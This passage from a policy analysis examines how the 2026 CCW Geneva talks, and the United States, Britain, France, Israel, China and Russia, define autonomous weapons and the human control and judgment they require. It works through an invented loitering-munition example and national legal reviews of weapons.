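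The combination must also be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose it was designed for, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. China wanted wording about purpose, which the group considered but did not adopt. A munition that can work either manually or autonomously therefore seems to be an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25, whichever mode its operator selects.

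Sari warns that, read literally, "capable" might cover individual sensors and computers because they could contribute to an attack. One answer is that the whole combination must have the capability, which would exclude a camera on its own, but a camera that can send data to a weapon is arguably part of such a combination. States may then have to decide whether to conduct a legal review of the camera.

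Under one sub-paragraph, a person who chooses targets in general terms, by giving the software a set of potential targets or their characteristics, does not take the weapon out of the definition. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" is different because the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the group themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. This is very close to the American distinction between a known column of tanks and any tank that happens to appear.

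The engagement must happen "in a way that results in loss of life". Taken alone, these words would classify a weapon by the outcome of each attack, a risk the Russian proposal also carried. The chair avoided this by explaining that "capable" also applies to the manner of engagement, so a munition that can kill a tank's crew is covered even if the crew has fled. The phrase still appears to leave out a weapon that can only injure people or destroy property, although the law of war also protects civilians from those harms.

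Finally, the weapon must be able to do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The test is what the weapon can do, so paragraph 25 covers an air defence gun that can fire by itself, even while an operator sits beside the stop button. It does not cover a weapon that physically cannot fire until somebody approves the target, however little thought the approval involves. Approval like that of the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name would be enough to exclude such a weapon.

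The chair's explanations make the definition much clearer, but they are not part of it. He called paragraph 25 a working characterisation, and its last sub-paragraph allows states to reach a different understanding later. A government that dislikes his reading could argue in 2027 that it accepted only the text itself.

### From "context-appropriate" to "control and human judgment"

Until the spring of 2026, the drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair's background paper on the phrase, written for the 2025 talks, appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The phrase was a compromise between most states, which wanted the word "control", and the United States, which preferred "judgment". "Context-appropriate" allowed the human role to vary.

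By the last session, the phrase no longer included the adjective. A separate paragraph on context mentioned the operational setting and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole. The chair then reversed the order of the remaining nouns and put "human" before "judgment" only. Israel welcomed this change, and Britain thought it better described how armed forces work.

Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. Norway's delegate called the new word order "already a major concession", according to the United Nations transcript. He wanted "human control" because it keeps people central to the use of force, leaves it to them to interpret the law, and requires that they can apply their judgments to the weapon. Greece also preferred the old order but could accept the new one because the next sentence made clear that humans exercise the control.

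Greece argued, probably correctly, that the order of the nouns mattered less than the sentence after it. In the chair's version, human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. A commander could satisfy the chair's wording entirely before launch, but Ireland's would require people to keep this ability afterwards.

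The reversed phrase remained. When In den Bosch summarised the adopted report a week later, he described a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and an account of how people exercise them. His short summary, in the United Nations transcript, does not mention a duty that continues throughout the operation.

States also argued about which law the human must apply. Panama, Bangladesh and Pakistan wanted "international law, in particular IHL", partly to avoid leaving out human rights law and state responsibility. Israel wanted only IHL. The chair chose wording from the convention's preamble that refers to the international law applicable in armed conflict. The United States had suggested something similar, and Norway had thought the American suggestion meant much the same as the broader wording, since human rights law can also apply in wartime.

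### What states removed

The chair himself made one large cut on 3 September, dropping a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. The United Nations transcript records his explanation that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Ukraine had also questioned the substance, asking whether the paragraph was meant to be as absolute as the bans on weapons of mass destruction, and Australia thought that any treaty version would need exceptions for work on countermeasures.

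Switzerland said the revised draft was the minimum it could accept and warned against further deletions. The United States thought the draft handled the general approach well but wanted to correct how it stated the law, and called this correction a technical exercise.

More cuts followed on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), another summary, adds that they removed the requirement for systems to work predictably and reliably, and a reference to ethical considerations.

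According to InternetUA, the American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session and proposed changes for some 15 hours, too fast for smaller delegations to follow. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria's public statement partly supports their account. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, but it did not name those delegations.

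It is unclear how much the text lost when "predictable" and "reliable" were removed. On 2 September, Australia and Singapore had supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Ukraine argued that any responsible commander would want both qualities and, according to the United Nations transcript, called the clause "ordinary common sense". Britain later pointed out that "predictable" is a technical term without a distinct legal meaning.

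According to the chair, the adopted text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement is useful but weaker. Staff who know that a munition mistakes one tractor in five for a tank could keep it away from farmland, but that would not make the munition more reliable.

Removing the human review of targets matters more for the human role. The removed text was probably a clause in the December 2025 draft that required a human to assess the legal obligations, especially the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The law still requires attackers to verify targets, but states that think a human must personally make the legal assessment can no longer cite an agreed sentence that says so.

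### The measures in paragraph 36

Paragraph 36 lists measures for exercising control and judgment. Earlier versions of these measures appear in the CCW GGE (2025) rolling text from 18 December, where each begins with "Ensure".

The first measure is a responsible chain of command and control, which was already in the 2019 principles. The December draft also included the human legal assessment and "due regard for ethical considerations" in the same clause. Israel found this combination confusing and wanted to keep only the chain of command. On 3 September the chair split the clause in two, hoping to give its opening more focus. A chain of command identifies who gave the order and who must answer for it, but it does not show how much that person knew about the target.

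The second measure is to limit the operation so that those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects. The December draft mentioned the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The chair later removed the number because he thought "scale of operation" covered it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Norway argued that requiring a new authorisation after a set number of engagements is a very practical way to keep a weapon's actions in line with the commander's intent. On 3 September the chair said that the revised measures partly followed the group's 2023 report. That report lists target types, duration, area and scale but not the number of engagements, so the number probably stayed out.

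The draft sets no maximum for any of these limits. The ICRC acknowledged during the debate that the draft gave no precise size for the area and no maximum length for a flight.

The third measure, sub-paragraph 36(d), concerns mission parameters. In December the draft barred a weapon from "significantly" modifying them without human intervention, even through machine learning during the mission. By September the draft allowed modifications that a human had made or authorised, and the chair had replaced "significantly" with the idea of a "material" change, which he found less ambiguous. Israel objected that a system might lawfully update itself within preset limits, and proposed forbidding only changes that would violate the law.

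The draft did not specify when the human must give the authorisation. At the river, a battalion might order its munition to attack tanks and authorise it in advance to switch to trucks if it finds none. A human would have authorised the change before anyone knew which trucks would be there. If such an authorisation is enough, 36(d) mainly prevents a weapon from setting limits that nobody considered. That would still rule out the self-taught attack on fuel trucks that the French ethics committee would forbid.

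The last measure in the September draft, as Human Rights Watch summarised it, is the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. A timer that makes the munition harmless after twenty minutes might count as neutralising it, but it would not let the commander cancel an attack in the tenth minute. A working radio link would let the commander do that, but only until the enemy jammed the signal.

It also matters whether a state has to adopt every measure. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional. Pakistan said the list was not a menu. Norway called the chair's introductory sentence "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That helped the group reach consensus, but it leaves unclear what a commander should do if one measure is impractical.

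### How four readers understand control

Canada's delegate said that a human uses judgment to determine what actions are necessary to make sure that the attack's anticipated effects comply with the law. Those actions may be direct or indirect control, before or during the attack. On this reading, indirect control isn't automatically enough, because somebody must first decide that it suits the circumstances. But Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, so a careful commander could omit some of them.

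Singapore's delegate objected to the Irish proposal for a capacity that lasts throughout the operation. The delegate used the example of an air defence crew with only seconds to react to argue that the proposal implied constant human control, contradicted the idea of autonomy and could not work in practice. Singapore also wanted the text to refer to "anticipated" effects, because the law judges attackers by what they could expect.

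Singapore's example is convincing for a single engagement. But an air defence system may remain switched on for weeks, during which an airline may reopen a route nearby. The crew can't reconsider each shot, but they can change the system's settings or turn it off before the first airliner arrives. Norway's reading, under which people must be able to apply a new judgment whenever the law calls for one, would require only this. The example therefore doesn't refute the Irish idea, though it shows why the wording needed more care.

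Turkey stated its interpretation just before the group adopted the report. It said that 36(d) does not prevent autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", and that control and human judgment create no new legal standard. It also recorded reservations about legal reviews and source code.

Most of this fits the text, since 36(d) restricts changes to the parameters and not what a weapon does within them. Navigation is easy to accept, but self-protection is harder because Turkey does not specify in the United Nations transcript whether it includes lethal force. A drone could protect itself by climbing to avoid gunfire or by attacking the person shooting at it. If a general permission to defend itself covers both, the drone could kill someone who did not match the target profile for its mission.

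In the ICRC's view, existing law requires users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of a particular attack. A timer, a closed road or a remote target area may all help them do this. This is compatible with Canada's reading, but the two differ over paragraph 36 because the ICRC considers every measure in it necessary, even though the details will vary. It argued that the draft was already flexible because it said that users "can" do certain things. For example, users must be able to deactivate a weapon but need not do so in every attack.

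The ICRC also wants rules that the group did not adopt. The working paper it presented before the session, ICRC (2026), recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to military objectives by nature. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a school becomes one only if, for example, soldiers use it as a barracks, and it may lose that status when they leave. A weapon with an outdated target list could then attack a school full of children. Restricting targets this way would reduce that danger without requiring a faster data link or a more attentive operator.

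### Mission command in all but name

Paragraph 36 describes something quite like mission command. An officer within a responsible chain of command sets the target types, the area and the duration, and the weapon then selects which objects to attack. The weapon must not materially change those limits without human authority, and people remain responsible for what it does. Armies already set similar limits, such as boundaries and no-fire areas, when they give subordinates room to act.

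Norway came closest to linking human control with mission command when it spoke of keeping the weapon's actions consistent with "command intent prior to activation". Canada's acceptance of indirect control fits the same model, because a commander who sends a platoon into a wood also exercises most of her control beforehand. Turkey's reading goes furthest, because it lets the weapon perform its functions without further authorisation once a human has authorised the parameters. Those functions include some form of self-protection, which soldiers also expect to manage for themselves.

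But the measures do not cover giving the weapon a purpose, and 36(d) rules out the initiative that subordinates are expected to show under mission command when a plan no longer makes sense. The Geneva text lets a machine choose targets but allows only people to change the mission. This division seems sensible, but it makes the commander's initial limits much more important than they would be if the commander were delegating to a lieutenant.

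### The November conference

The experts had asked the convention's Seventh Review Conference to endorse their elements and decide on further work. When delegations arrived in Geneva on 16 November, they disagreed about how ambitious that work should be. On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, had called for a strict mandate to negotiate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises The Guardian, the Irish-led plan was for an expert group to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year.

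A slower proposal would have had states negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, reported in the newsletter Spoiler Alert that a clear majority supported the 2028 deadline early in the week, while about a dozen states backed the one-year version (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a ban, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough.

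The wording became weaker as the week went on. By Thursday evening, somebody had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "instrument" had appeared as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon, delegates were looking at a "framework protocol", a term that Løvold reports nobody really seemed to understand. Later versions offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions.

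At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the screen showed a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both that phrase and the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 neither was in the text. Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The talks ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

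Under the final mandate, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. States will decide after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and JURIST reports that the experts will make a recommendation. The mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. Yet any state can still object to the content and then to making it binding, so a government that opposes both can spend two years helping to write the text without losing anything.

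Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold concluded that states wanting binding rules would have to seek them outside the convention. Governments did this with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, after talks in the CCW had disappointed them. Both treaties are stricter than anything states could agree on in the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

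When the experts reconvene in 2027, they will have a definition to build on and a phrase about the human role that every delegation accepted. They will get the 25 negotiating days in the Irish plan only if states agree to that schedule separately. They still have to settle whether a commander who made a sound judgment before launch must be able to act on a different judgment afterwards.

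## The same weapon judged under each definition

This comparison uses an invented weapon that resembles real ones. At 2 a.m. a battalion commander launches one loitering munition over 10 square kilometres of riverside farmland. For 30 minutes it searches for armoured vehicles that match a stored profile, and it dives into the first match it finds. The enemy jams the radio link soon after launch, and the munition continues without it, as designed. It cannot learn or change its profile in flight, and it disarms itself if it finds nothing. The commander's staff watched the fields by drone until an hour before launch. They saw five parked tractors and no traffic, and nobody has seen a particular tank there.

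*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) treats this kind of task as the standard case of autonomous target selection, in which people fix a category of target and the weapon finds individual members of it. Sari does not think a missile selects a target when people chose that target beforehand. At the other extreme, he thinks no deployed weapon can yet do all the work of a targeting staff.

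The table gives the most likely answers. Several are inferences, because none of these governments has ruled on this exact weapon. The American row uses the 2023 directive, which the Pentagon may have replaced.

| Text or state | Is it an autonomous weapon? | Is the human role enough? | Who must have judged what, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes. The operator chose a type of target and no particular vehicle. | Probably, if senior officials approved the weapon for this use. | Officials, before development and fielding: whether the design allows appropriate judgment. The commander, before launch: whether this attack is lawful and within the approved limits. |
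| United Kingdom | Probably "automated", but the 2022 policy covers it anyway. | Probably, if officials think the parameters give meaningful control. | A person with legal duties, before launch: the likely effects and whether the law permits them. |
| France | Partially autonomous, under the ethics committee's 2021 test. | Yes, if the munition cannot leave its framework. | The commander, before launch: the situation, the task and its limits. |
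| Israel | Its Geneva statements do not settle this. | Probably, if the attack is lawful. | People can judge through design, planning and activation. Israel says the law requires no human determination for each use. |
| China | It falls between the two classes in the 2022 paper. | No under that paper, because nobody can suspend it. Perhaps under China's 2026 proposals. | Each government decides. |
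| Russia | No. It is ordnance, and an operator arguably took part by setting its task. | Each state decides. | The official who orders its use needs adequate knowledge of how it works. |
| Geneva text | Yes. It can select and kill without an operator. | Probably, though states disagree about changes after launch. | People, before launch: whether the anticipated effects will comply with the law. |

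### The threshold of autonomy

The American directive and the Geneva text lead to the same label here, but the American label depends on what the operator selected, while the Geneva label depends on what the weapon can do.

Britain has sometimes argued that weapons like this one do not select targets. According to Sari, Britain said in 2018 that systems such as Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, can detect a target from parameters a controller has set, but cannot both detect and select one by their own reasoning. On that view, the commander selected the target when her staff loaded the profile. But if three armoured vehicles are in the fields, the flight path and the software determine which crew dies. The commander did not choose among them, so it is hard to see how she had already selected the target.

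China has had two definitions that lead to opposite answers. Taddeo and Blanchard record one that the People's Liberation Army published in 2011, which covers weapons that use AI to "automatically pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". The munition fits this definition if its matching software counts as AI. It does not fit the diplomats' five-feature class, because it discriminates and does not evolve. The army's wording is fifteen years old and may be obsolete, but it suggests that Chinese officers once had a much more ordinary idea of these weapons than China's negotiators later put forward.

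Russia can also classify the munition either way. Under its own definition the munition is ordnance and therefore not an autonomous weapon, but in September Russia joined the consensus on a working characterisation that covers it.

If the United States labels the weapon "autonomous", two senior reviews follow. Britain's choice between "automated" and "autonomous" would change little, while Russia's label could exclude the weapon from the discussion altogether.

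### The moment of judgment

Most of the answers in the table place the important human judgment before launch, but Sari argues that one part of it cannot be finished by then. He divides the duty to verify a target into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and picking out the person or object. At five to two the commander can do much of the first three. She can study the fields, ask how often the software confuses tractors with tanks, and decide that enemy armour is a lawful target. She cannot pick out a vehicle that nobody has found, so Sari concludes that the duty continues until the munition finds one.

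In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff first build a file on a possible target and check the quality of the intelligence. They then formally validate the target by considering whether it is lawful and whether the rules of engagement permit the attack. Somebody approves the target and ranks it against others, and the crew must positively identify it before firing. With the munition, a single match between its sensor readings and the target profile replaces the formal validation, the approval and the final identification.

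Sari reads the ICRC as suggesting that the operator must complete verification before launch. If he is right that this is impossible, the requirement would seem to rule out the munition. Yet the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack tanks, presumably because a tank is a military objective wherever it is. Identifying the individual vehicle would then matter less to the legal assessment for a tank than for a lorry.

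It still adds something, because the crew may be surrendering or the "tank" may be a tractor. Sari also points out that the proportionality assessment depends on verification, since a commander who does not know which tank the munition will hit cannot tell who is near it. In empty fields, the commander can reasonably estimate the harm for any tank the munition might find. If there were a village inside the circle, the estimate for a tank at its edge would be useless for one beside the school. Sari's argument is therefore strongest against large or inhabited search areas, and fairly weak against this one.

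### The power to stop

Suppose the jamming fails and the link stays open. Nobody has to approve the attack, but an operator can watch and call it off.

Most of the labels stay the same. The munition becomes "operator-supervised" under the American directive, but it is still an autonomous weapon. It still needs the senior review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover the defence of bases, vehicles and vessels, and this one is searching for targets to attack. The Geneva characterisation still covers it, Russia can still call it ordnance, and France's ethics committee would still call it partially autonomous.

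China's 2022 paper is the exception, because a working link lets people suspend the munition and so may move it into the acceptable class. An enemy could reverse that by jamming the link. France's 2016 definition also depended on a link and had a similar weakness. A government can hardly base a legal category on a link that the enemy can jam, unless it requires the weapon to stop when the link fails.

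The human role may change much more than the labels. If a patrol reports at ten past two that refugees are crossing the fields, the commander can now act on the report, which she could not do in the original case. Norway wanted this ability in Geneva. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the group finished its work that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control". That reading is compatible with Norway's position, since a commander can be able to intervene without steering the weapon throughout, but it would also be compatible with having no link to the weapon at all.

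How much an open link helps depends partly on how many munitions the operator has to watch. An operator with one munition can watch it for the whole half hour, but an operator with twenty has an average of 90 seconds for each. The staff might also plan less carefully because they expect to be able to recall the munition. If the enemy then jammed the link, they would be worse off than if they had never had one.

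### Twenty seconds to approve

Now an operator must approve each target and has 20 seconds to do it. This version also needs the open link, because the operator can't approve a target if the radio is down.

The American and Geneva labels can differ in this case. Under the directive, the munition appears to be semi-autonomous if the service intends to use it only in this way. In Geneva, it is still an autonomous weapon if the battalion can switch the approval off, but not if a lock physically prevents an unapproved attack. Two munitions could therefore give their operators the same picture and the same 20 seconds but have different labels in Geneva because one has such a switch, even if nobody used it that night.

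Neither label depends on what the operator can do in those 20 seconds. The operator can supply the element that was missing at launch, because an actual vehicle is now on the screen. However, NATO staff would have validated a planned target in advance, and nobody has validated this vehicle. The operator must identify it, decide whether it is lawful to attack and look for civilians before the time runs out.

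Twenty seconds may be enough to review a tank in good light, because its shape is nearly enough to establish its legal status and people standing beside it would probably be visible. On a poor thermal image at 2 a.m., the operator may only be able to confirm that the software has found something warm and roughly the right size. More time would not have helped the Israeli officer who only listened for a man's voice, so the information an operator uses matters at least as much as the time available.

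A tired operator with 20 seconds and a blurred picture to approve targets over a town may exercise less judgment than the commander who launched the original munition over fields her staff had been watching. Yet if the approval lock is physical, the Geneva definition covers the commander's munition but not the operator's weapon. A state could avoid the new text by adding the lock, even if it gave the operator almost nothing to look at.

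### Control over effects

In the next version, the link is lost again and nobody approves the target, but the search area grows to 100 square kilometres, a circle about 11 kilometres across. Every label in the table stays the same.

The commander knows much less about the larger circle, because the same staff with the same drone can give each field only a tenth of the attention. That circle probably includes farms, roads and perhaps a village, and she must predict what the munition would do in any of them.

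As a rough calculation, suppose the software has a 2 percent chance of mistaking any given tractor for a tank, and that these mistakes are independent. If the munition inspects all five tractors in the original area without meeting a tank first, the chance that it attacks one is about 10 percent. If it inspects all 50 in the larger area, again without meeting a tank first, the chance is about 64 percent. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the munition cannot search ten times as much ground in the same half hour. But the commander does not know which part it will search, so she cannot concentrate her precautions there.

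Britain and the ICRC both argue that control over effects can matter more than control over the machine, and this case supports them. Nobody could steer or recall the munition over the smaller area or the larger one, but the commander lost much of her ability to confine the harm when she changed one number in the mission plan.

A prohibition in the July draft of the Geneva text comes closest to covering this change. It barred the use of these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it. The chair's later summary of the adopted report mentions prohibitions but does not give their wording. Even under the July version, somebody would have to decide whether 100 square kilometres was too much. Neither the American nor the French rules set a maximum.

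Widening the search area can change how a homing missile is classified. A crew that fires one at a tank it has seen is using a semi-autonomous weapon under the US definition. Sari observes that if the crew lets the seeker lock on to any vehicle of that type within a search area, the missile becomes much like the munition in this example. Enlarging the munition's own search area from 10 to 100 square kilometres crosses no such threshold, although it puts civilians in the additional 90 square kilometres at risk.

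### A target the commander did not name

In the last version, the area is the original one and the link is still lost, but the munition may choose a new type of target to serve the commander's intent, which is to keep enemy tanks from crossing the river before dawn. At twenty past two the munition has found no tanks, but its software classifies three lorries near the bank as carrying bridge sections, and the munition attacks the first one.

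A lieutenant who attacked the bridge sections instead of a tank would deserve praise. The tanks cannot cross without them, so the attack serves the commander's purpose better than destroying one tank would. This is also the only version in which the munition's behavior is anything like disciplined initiative.

France would react most strongly, because it would have to refuse this munition, as it would the one that learned on its own to attack fuel trucks. Britain would probably reclassify the munition from automated to autonomous because it now acts on a goal, but the change would not prohibit it.

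The American and Geneva labels do not change, because the munition was already autonomous, but the rules on its use might still prevent it from being used this way. If American officials had approved it only for armoured vehicles, they would need to review it again. Under the Geneva safeguard on mission parameters, it is unclear whether "stop the crossing" counts as authority to attack whatever would help. If it does, the safeguard would restrict little, because any commander could state her purpose broadly enough to cover almost anything. Israel would apparently accept the change as long as the attack was lawful. China's ban would not apply, because the munition still discriminates between targets. The Russian definition would still exclude it.

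The commander's role shrinks more here than in any other version. Before launch she judged that enemy armour in those fields would be a lawful target. She made no judgment about lorries, which are harder to judge. A civilian lorry carrying bridge sections can be a lawful target at twenty past two and stop being one once it has unloaded. It may also have been carrying timber all along. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature would rule out switching to civilian lorries, however well the switch served the mission.

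The commander could keep her role by listing military bridging vehicles as a second target type before launch. Her staff could then test the profile, look for similar civilian vehicles and decide whether to take the risk. The munition might attack the same lorry, but a person would have considered that kind of attack beforehand.

### Who decides what is enough

If the original munition mistakes one of the tractors for a tank and kills a farmer asleep in the cab, the mistake alone does not show that the human role was too small. The legal test is what the commander could reasonably have expected, so somebody has to decide whether an hour-old drone picture and a 2 percent error rate were good enough.

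In the United States, the officials who approved the weapon and the commander's superiors would be the first to consider that question. In Britain it would be officials, in France the chain of command, and in Israel the military's lawyers. China and Russia insist that each government may answer it for itself. In every case, the state that used the weapon is the first, and often the only one, to assess its conduct.

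The Geneva text gives other governments shared terms for disputing that assessment. They could ask who set the area, what effects that person anticipated and why nobody could call the munition back, but they have no agreed minimum to compare the answers with. Governments would judge this case in several different ways. Austria warned in September against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations transcript.

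## What legal reviewers and other states can check

A state's lawyers can examine a new weapon before its forces use it, with access to the engineers and the test results. No treaty gives other governments a right to inspect an autonomous weapon or to see the records of an attack, so most of what they know about human control comes from the state that claims to exercise it.

### A legal review from start to finish

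Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon counts as new if it is new to that state, so a state party that buys a foreign munition off the shelf has to review it even if the maker's government already has. SIPRI's note for a March 2026 side event, on UNODA's page for the Geneva talks, places legal reviews in the procurement phase, when officials also specify how people and the machine will interact. At that stage the buyer can still ask for a different interface or decide not to buy the weapon.

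Suppose an army wants to buy the munition that searched the riverside farmland. The army's lawyers need to know what the warhead does, what the target profile contains, how often the software mistakes something else for a tank, and what the munition does when it loses its communications link. They also need the draft manual and the training plan, because some weapons are safe only if their operators know when not to launch them. Much of this evidence comes from the manufacturer, which has an interest in making the sale.

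Error rates take a lot of testing to establish. If the software makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials with tractors, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. They need about 150 trials without a mistake to rule out an error rate above 2 percent, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1 percent. They also need separate trials for tractors at night or in snow.

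Delegates in Geneva argued about how much of this to write down. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026, Australia wanted "realistic" restored to a clause on simulations. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, warned that deleting "variable" before "environments" would allow testing in too narrow a range of places. Britain thought simulations unnecessary where other evidence is good enough. That is reasonable for a gun with a simple sensor, but for software that learned from images, simulation may be the only affordable way to run thousands of trials, even though simulated conditions such as fog are only as accurate as the programmers' knowledge of them.

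The lawyers then check whether the weapon is unlawful in itself, on grounds such as unnecessary suffering or indiscriminate effects. They also apply the weapons treaties their state has joined, which differ from state to state. If the munition scattered small bomblets, Britain, France and Australia would probably have to reject it under the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which does not bind the United States, Israel, China or Russia.

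With a rifle, reviewers can mostly stop there and leave distinction and proportionality to the soldier who aims it. In an autonomous munition, software does part of that soldier's work, so reviewers must also ask whether a commander could use the munition lawfully where the army plans to send it. Boulanin and colleagues list three conditions to check: people must be able to foresee the weapon's effects, limit them as the law requires, and trace them to someone. A reviewer who agrees with Norway in its dispute with Israel will also look for a way to act on a new judgment after launch, while one who agrees with Israel may accept the same munition without it.

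Legal reviewers often approve a weapon with conditions. They might clear a munition for use only against armoured vehicles, for at most 30 minutes, and never within two kilometres of a village. These conditions protect people only if the state includes them in the manual, the training course and the rules of engagement. Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its findings or to use reviewers who are independent of the officials buying the weapon.

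### When a weapon becomes new again

Engineers keep changing a weapon after its review. In September, Britain proposed a new review for any modification with a "material impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. It said reviewers were more familiar with the term "material" than with "substantial", the word in the draft. The chair adopted "material" throughout the draft the next day, according to the United Nations transcript.

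The word "material" is easy to apply to hardware. New paint isn't a material change, but a battery that doubles the munition's flight time is, because it changes the anticipated effects even though the software stays the same. Retraining is harder to judge. Engineers who teach the software to recognise one more type of tank may also change how it classifies tractors, since the same network does both jobs. They can't tell whether the change was material until they have tested the retrained software.

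A reviewer could require engineers to test every new version of a munition's software on a fixed library of recorded images, which a computer can do in hours, and order field trials only if the results change. This would detect whether the munition had become worse at telling tractors from tanks, but it would miss errors in situations that the library doesn't include.

If a weapon learns during a mission, lawyers cannot have reviewed the version that attacks. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, records worries about machine learning and continuously updated systems. States could freeze the software at launch or review the limits of what it may learn. Freezing is simpler, and most armies have little reason to object to it for a munition that flies for half an hour. There is a stronger reason to let an undersea vehicle adapt during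 a two-month patrol, but reviewers would then have to test the learning process as well as the vehicle itself.

### Who must review, and who does

Additional Protocol I binds Britain, France, Australia, China and Russia. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel and Turkey never signed it. Australia told the United Nations that AI capabilities must comply with the law throughout their life cycle and cited Article 36 of the protocol as the source of its duty to review them. The Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules, and Israel also describes review as national practice.

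According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the United States considers legal review a duty under customary law, which would bind it even without the treaty. That status is doubtful, since Ukraine's delegate called review only an "emerging standard" in September and Turkey refused to treat the Geneva wording on the subject as settled custom.

Joining the protocol is also a poor guide to whether a state reviews its weapons. Ukraine pointed out that some states outside it have effective review procedures and that some parties have none. Nobody keeps an official count, but lawyers who study the subject usually put the number of states with a known standing procedure at fewer than about twenty, compared with more than 170 parties to the protocol. The true number may be higher, since a state can review weapons without announcing it.

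The Geneva drafts left states outside Additional Protocol I room to avoid legal reviews of weapons. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected that the draft listed reviews among measures "in addition to" legal obligations, although Article 36 of the protocol already makes them an obligation. By September, the draft used "must" for reviews but added a qualifier about each state's own obligations. The wording therefore creates no new duty, either for parties to the protocol or for states that do not accept a duty to conduct reviews.

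### How a definition changes the reviewer's work

Article 36 requires states to review new weapons regardless of how autonomous they are. Russia can call a self-targeting drone "ordnance" and exclude it from the Russian definition of an autonomous weapon, but it still has to review the drone as a new weapon. A high threshold for autonomy does affect which weapons fall under the special rules for autonomous weapons. If the Geneva safeguards on mission parameters ever become binding, a government whose definition excludes a munition could review it without checking for those safeguards. In the United States, whether a weapon is classed as autonomous also affects whether it needs senior review.

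A broad definition of an autonomous weapon gives reviewers more to do. If sensors and computers count as parts of the weapon, states may have to review them too, though Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, isn't sure that states intended this. Suppose a brigade has five kinds of sensor, three analysis programs and four kinds of munition. If any sensor can pass data through any program to any munition, there are 60 possible chains, and updating one program changes 20 of them.

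A legal office could not test all 60 chains after every update, but it could review the connections by setting conditions for the data that a munition accepts. For example, a target location might have to be less than two minutes old and accurate to ten metres, whichever drone supplied it. Any sensor that met the conditions could then join the network, and only a change to the conditions would need a new review. This is less thorough than testing each chain, because components that work well alone can fail together.

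In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) would drop the category of autonomous weapons. They argue that autonomy doesn't define a class of weapon because engineers can add it to almost any weapon, and that a focus on autonomous weapons may overlook decision-support software that leads to many more civilian deaths. They want reviewers to examine particular capabilities, such as facial recognition. This would cover a program like Lavender, which the Geneva definition does not. But lawyers still need a boundary for deciding what to review, and "capability" is even harder to delimit than "weapon", since path planning and obstacle avoidance are capabilities too.

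### Turkey's reservations

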